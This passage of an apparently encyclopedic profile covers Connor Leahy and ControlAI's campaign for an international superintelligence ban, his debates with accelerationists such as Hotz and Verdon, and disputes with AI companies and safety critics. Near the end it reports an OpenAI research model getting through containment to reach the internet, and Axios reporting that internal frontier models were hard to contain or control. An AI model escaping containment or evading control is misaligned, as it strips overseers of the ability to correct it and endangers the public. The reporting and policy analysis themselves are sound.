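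His solution is to police the work that comes before the file exists. Large data centres are about as conspicuous as centrifuges, and the companies' employees "go to parties and brag about building superintelligence", he said. So for now, inspectors would know where to look. Alfour admitted that superintelligence gets easier to build every year and that more things become precursors to it. If the science takes decades, a ban has to last for decades too, and it would have to cover more and more ordinary computing to keep working. This seems a more serious problem than finding today's data centres.

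Some countries might also refuse to sign a treaty, or sign and cheat. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out while Canada and its allies stood by. Alfour repeated that no country could control a superintelligence, but he granted that there is a real race before anyone builds one, in which stronger systems bring advantages. A government that accepts both claims has a reason to get as close to superintelligence as it can without reaching it, though nobody knows exactly where that threshold is.

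The argument from shared interest can persuade only leaders who believe nobody could control a superintelligence. President Trump evidently doesn't believe this. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, during the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

Leahy's favourite precedents are two agreements from 1987: a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually ratified the protocol, but manufacturers could find substitutes for those chemicals and no government hoped to use them to dominate the others. The nuclear treaty is a better comparison. The two rivals inspected each other's sites and destroyed a whole class of missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Enemies can evidently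 agree on a ban and check it, but a ban that lasts three decades may not be long enough for Leahy's purpose.

Leahy also uses the argument about rivals selectively. He told senators that he doesn't advocate slowing down data centres because the companies would move to China or rogue states and keep trying to build superintelligence there. A ban on superintelligence would give the companies the same reason to move. The sanctions and military threats are meant to deal with this, so his proposal depends on governments being willing to use them.

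ControlAI presents a national ban as a first step towards an agreement, and Browne wants Britain to go first and then gather a coalition. A British ban would require little sacrifice but would achieve little by itself. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's British campaign, told Fortune (2026) that the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. An American ban would require a much larger sacrifice and have a much larger effect.

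### What the campaign has achieved

ControlAI says it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. By August it reported briefing more than 400 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and listed over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and John Whittingdale. In the United States, where Leahy leads the work, the group reports more than 100 briefings since mid-2025 and more than 195,000 messages from citizens to their representatives.

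All these figures are ControlAI's own, and most of them measure effort. The American briefings include congressional staff as well as members, and one person can send many messages. The list of British supporters is better evidence, because politicians put their names to it in public. But Leahy told the Senate that the British coalition was calling for binding regulation, which could mean much less than a ban. Supporters' reasons also vary, and not all of them are arguments for stopping AI development. Berger complained to Fortune that Britain was being left behind in AI development and needed to act to keep "even a tiny stake" in it.

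The campaign has brought the subject to legislators' attention. Peers discussed an international moratorium in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, and one who had co-chaired Parliament's AI group for nine years said he was increasingly alarmed. ControlAI has also testified to four Canadian parliamentary committees. None of this has led to a ban in any country.

Little of it leads back to Leahy's posts on X. ControlAI credits its British support partly to messages from constituents, and its main method is to brief politicians in person. Samuel Buteau, who runs ControlAI's work in Canada, briefed 34 lawmakers there in February 2026 alone. The group also helps journalists and online creators make material about superintelligence, and its press list includes an April 2026 Washington Post article on AI doom influencers. Leahy's contribution is easiest to see in his testimony and in the American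 briefings.

He told the senators that the main obstacle was ignorance, because most of the lawmakers he met had never heard of the problem and few disagreed once they learned of it. That may have been true of the lawmakers who agreed to meet him. But by the end of September, Trump was promising to win the race to superintelligence, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to confront the danger, had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

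## Disputes with accelerationists, AI companies and critics within AI safety

Steinhauser shares Leahy's fear and objected only mildly. Leahy has had sharper disputes with accelerationists, who think restricting AI is the greater danger, and with the companies that build it. Some AI safety researchers have also attacked his company, his candour and his fitness to speak for their cause.

### Accelerationists

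The best-known accelerationist is Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who co-founded the hardware startup Extropic and posts on X as Beff Jezos. According to Studio Dirt, around the time Forbes revealed his identity in late 2023, the account had 67,100 followers. That is more than twice as many as Leahy had in 2026.

Part of the accelerationist case is that slow progress does harm. In a live audio discussion on Twitter, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), one speaker said society's main problem since the 1970s had been too little change. Without growth, he argued, people miss out on welfare gains, and politics becomes a fight over who gets what. He asked if that was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Accelerationists also think people learn what a technology does by using it, which is why The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*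 presents them as opponents of the precautionary principle. Some argue that humanity needs faster AI development to survive, according to ABC News' *The AI Insiders Who Want the Controversial Technology to Be Developed Faster* (2024).

The other part is about who controls AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants AI to be open source so that a few large companies and government agencies can't control access to it, Fortune (2024) reported during his quarrel on X with fellow investor Vinod Khosla. Reason's interview with Verdon, *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), is subtitled "Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?"

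George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated Leahy for 90 minutes in 2023. Hotz said he wasn't e/acc but shared its main fear, that AI would concentrate power in a few hands. He thought the amount of intelligence in the world would rise whatever anyone did, and that people could influence only who got it. He compared the bad outcome to a chicken farm, where one man rules many chickens because he is smarter. He wasn't afraid of living among superintelligences, as long as no small group had one when he didn't. He wanted developers to publish their models so that everyone could run their own AI, which would protect them from spam, scams and propaganda produced by other people's AIs.

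Leahy agreed with much of this. He said that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist would in a sense be worse than one that wiped everyone out by accident. But he didn't expect anyone to have such control. Unless someone solves the control problem first, he said, nobody will have a superintelligence on their side, and the machines will fight or work with one another and ignore people. Hotz doubted that thousands of competing AIs would ever agree to kill everyone. Leahy answered that they wouldn't have to agree, because each could pursue its own aim that had no place for humans.

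Earlier in the debate, Leahy had asked Hotz whether, with enough money and time, he could make a version of Meta's Llama model that nobody could jailbreak. Hotz said no, but he considered that a question of security, since an AI can be on its owner's side and still fall for a trick. Leahy accepted the distinction. It doesn't help Hotz much, because an AI that a cleverer AI can fool protects its owner poorly. Hotz himself said that a weaker intelligence could never stand up to a stronger one, so his plan works only if nobody gets far ahead.

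Leahy later asked what the two of them should do if they discovered a much better algorithm in a basement. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because otherwise federal agents would take it. He expected such a discovery to give a tenfold advantage at most, too little to upset the balance of power. Leahy replied that the advantage could compound, since a thousand copies of a brilliant system could work on the next improvement. He added that publishing would also give the algorithm to the few people on Twitter who say they want humanity dead. Hotz granted this, and compared it to terrorists being able to use Signal, an encrypted messaging app that he thinks does great good.

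Leahy and Hotz disagreed most clearly about a hypothetical weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and that would destroy the universe. Hotz said that if such a weapon were possible, everyone was dead anyway, because only an unbelievable degree of tyranny could stop people from building it, and he would rather die than live under that. Leahy thought large numbers of people could agree not to build it and remain free in most other ways. Hotz thought such agreements could work only in groups small enough for the members to know one another.

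They came closer to agreeing on computing power. Leahy wanted a temporary limit on the total computation anyone could use to train a model. Hotz rejected a fixed number, but said he would support a rule against any organisation holding more than half of the world's computing power, or perhaps more than a fifth. Leahy thought it wouldn't be enough to stop any one organisation from getting too far ahead of the rest, because more than a hundred already had the computers to do catastrophic damage if they found the right software. His limit would stop all of them from reaching a dangerous level.

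Near the end, Leahy said that if Hotz could tell him how to make an AI that cared about people, the problem would be solved and they could talk about accelerationism again. Hotz didn't think such an AI was possible, and planned to treat his own AI as a friend and hope for the best. He was thus more pessimistic than Leahy about the technical problem, but still wanted to press on. Publishing the models imposes on everyone else a risk that he is entitled to take only for himself.

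His fear of governments is harder to dismiss. The treaty that Leahy later described to Canadian senators would need inspectors, sanctions and possibly armies, and a state powerful enough to police the others might exempt itself. Leahy's ban would also apply to governments, but that protects people only if someone can enforce it against the strongest ones. In 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz was still weighing the dangers of one dominant AI against those of many in *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

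Leahy's debate with Verdon came out on 3 February 2024 and lasted about three hours. Verdon emphasised growth and adaptability and warned of too much legislation and centralised control, according to the host's summary in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). They began by discussing whether society should ban any technology at all, with examples including leaded petrol, a hypothetical way to destroy the universe, and open-source designs for the F-16 fighter jet. Leaded petrol is the most useful example because governments did ban it, without the tyranny that Hotz predicted. But they acted after decades of harm, and drivers had another fuel to switch to.

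Mowshowitz judged in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* (2024) that Verdon and Leahy had fairly similar ideas of how the world works. He complained that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones, but thought Verdon had asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which lacked good answers. Mowshowitz's praise for Verdon counts for more than his complaint because he is worried about extinction too.

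Some of the disagreement is about what would be lost if AI replaced people. A commenter on Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, identified a central crux in the e/acc claim that nobody needs to worry about unconscious "zombie" superintelligences because conscious ones would outcompete them. If that were true, a future without humans would still contain minds that enjoyed it. Leahy had told Hotz that he wasn't trying to maximise anything of that kind. He said he likes his family and humans, and wants his friends to be alive in fifty years.

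The debate was civil, but afterward on X, Verdon accused Leahy of grandstanding and then of having called for violence. Mowshowitz explains that Leahy had been talking about the limits society puts on competition, which the state ultimately backs with force. He called the accusation nonsense, though he thought Leahy had made a tactical mistake by giving Verdon the opening. Verdon had taken the remark calmly during the debate. Studio Dirt recounts that Verdon had told Forbes he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of his online persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified". If so, people who follow the dispute only on X see its more intense side, which is less likely to change anyone's mind.

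### AI companies

Leahy and the AI companies disagree about who should decide when to stop. Conjecture's leadership made his case in June 2023, in a reply to the anonymous forum post *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). They wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence by choice, not because the market or investors had forced them to. As evidence, they cited a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Three months earlier, Leahy had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, which no leader of the three companies had signed. Conjecture now went further, arguing that without a solution to alignment a reasonable organisation would stop, and that anyone who wanted to end the race should push for a ban on superintelligence.

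The companies' main alternative is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to adding safeguards or stopping when its models reach set danger thresholds. Leahy says these policies let the companies keep racing. A company that writes its own policy chooses the thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and carries on until they do. In April 2024, Fortune published his comparison of AI firms policing AI to oil companies solving climate change. The comparison is fair about the conflict of interest but less fair about the companies' candour, since several of their leaders had publicly listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a risk.

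In a 2023 essay, Leahy and Alfour also criticised people who privately want AI development to halt but publicly ask for less because a halt seems politically impossible. They considered this dishonest and a bad strategy, because politicians won't take a halt seriously while its supporters keep quiet, and the supporters then cite the politicians' lack of interest as a reason to stay quiet. The case for asking for less is that a weak rule that passes may do more good than a strong one that doesn't. Someone can hold that view honestly if they also say what they would prefer. Since then, a senator and a congressman have proposed a ban, and employees of AI companies have endorsed it under their own names, so the political limits were less fixed than they looked in 2023. The summer's hacking incidents probably did more to change those limits than the essay did.

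The companies answer that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe, and that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would take the lead. Leahy once made the first argument himself. EleutherAI planned to release large models so that more people could do safety research, and researchers did use GPT-J for valuable work, including a well-known study of how a language model stores facts. But GPT-J was only about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3, so its usefulness is evidence that safety researchers need good models, not that anyone has to build the most powerful ones.

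On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before staff may use a research model and another before its release.

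OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable projects and resumed with better containment, which is roughly what a defender of scaling policies would hope for. But it stopped for eleven days, after the model had got through the earlier containment, and the company itself decided when it was safe to resume. Leahy wants to take that decision away from the companies. He also expects that there would be no chance to improve the containment after a superintelligence got through it.

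On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

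Leahy also makes Anthropic's last point, which is a problem for any policy that relies on checks before release, because the model already exists by then. The companies can reply that they know how hard these models are to control only because they built them. That knowledge is worth the risk if somebody else would soon have built the same models with less care, but nobody would need it if governments could stop everyone from building them. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether governments can enforce a ban.

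### Critics within AI safety

Two anonymous writers, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, wrote the forum post that prompted Conjecture's reply. They advised people not to work at Conjecture, and donors not to give it more money until it had addressed their concerns.

They judged most of Conjecture's published research to be worse than the average machine learning conference paper. They wrote that the company had raised about $10 million and was producing isolated observations with little evidence and too much confidence. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak, which it had already admitted in public. But a team there also wrote an early post on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret and later became a standard tool of interpretability research. In the comments, a reader named Marius defended the company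 for publishing preliminary results and said that this line of work had already led independent researchers to change direction. The autoencoder post's lead author had left by then because Conjecture had moved on to something else.

The accusations about Leahy's candour are more serious and harder to check. The writers had heard that he told investors Conjecture was mainly interested in products and told safety funders something different. They had also heard that the company overstated to governments its standing among AI safety researchers. They gave no details because their sources had asked for confidentiality. Marius had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce existential risk. The writers then clarified that they were accusing him only of giving the impression that products came first, not of hiding his concern about existential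 risk. Without a named source or a copy of a pitch, an outsider can't tell who is right.

One of their examples, which is easier to check, dates from 2019, when Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2. His model was much worse than OpenAI's. On a standard test of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, it scored 43.79, against 18.34 for the full GPT-2 and 29.41 for the smallest version. He later explained that he had let training and test data mix, and that he had taken his samples from a model about halfway through its training. The writers saw a lack of rigour that he hadn't outgrown, though they also called the project impressive for an undergraduate. He made this mistake as a student and corrected it in public, so it seems weak evidence about how he behaved with investors years later.

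Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It said that most of the content came from confidential discussions with about fifteen people who recommended grants for the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. The writers replied that over 90% of the content was based on public information and their own impressions. They softened the tone, made it clearer that Leahy had admitted his GPT-2 errors, and removed a reference to a private conversation and some figures on growth plans, but kept their recommendations. Conjecture also suspected that the post was motivated by its criticism of effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers denied this and said they shared some of those concerns. Conjecture offered a public debate, but the writers said they didn't have the capacity for one.

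The objection that Leahy spread the technology he now warns about has more substance. In 2019 he planned to release his full GPT-2 model, but OpenAI and a safety researcher talked him out of it. He then published it a week after OpenAI released its own. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large models would help alignment. A year later Conjecture adopted a secrecy policy stricter than the writers would have recommended. The writers also held EleutherAI partly responsible for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's founder had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

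Conjecture answered that releasing small models had both costs and benefits, and that these releases came before Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind project which showed how to get much better results from a model of a given size. The writers found Leahy's arguments for release plausible. The arguments are convincing about the direct risk, since GPT-J was far too weak to threaten anyone, but less so about the indirect effects. EleutherAI was aiming for a model as large as GPT-3, and it attracted sponsors who wanted the capabilities and had little interest in safety. Conjecture told the big companies that a reasonable organisation stops when it has no solution to alignment. By that standard, EleutherAI should have stopped too. Leahy's record makes him a less convincing judge of other people's recklessness, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

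The writers also feared that his "alarmist" outreach would make policymakers take extinction less seriously, and they doubted that calling AGI "god-like" helped. Some commenters disagreed. Erik, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought Leahy was a decent expert for governments to listen to, and said he would rank closer to 10 people above him than 100. Another was usually glad to find Leahy in a news article and thought he had improved it. After the Verdon debate, a commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected to Leahy's "culture war-esque public persona" and doubted that it would help, but admitted that people might admire it in hindsight if everything went well.

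So far, the fear that he would put politicians off looks exaggerated. Two Canadian parliamentary committees have since heard from him, and ControlAI, which made him its US Director, has won the public support of many British lawmakers. Other people did much of the work to win that support, and politicians who found him off-putting may have stayed away. But the critics warned in 2023 that his outreach might make politicians less willing to hear from other people who warn about extinction, and in 2026 legislators were discussing the subject more than ever.
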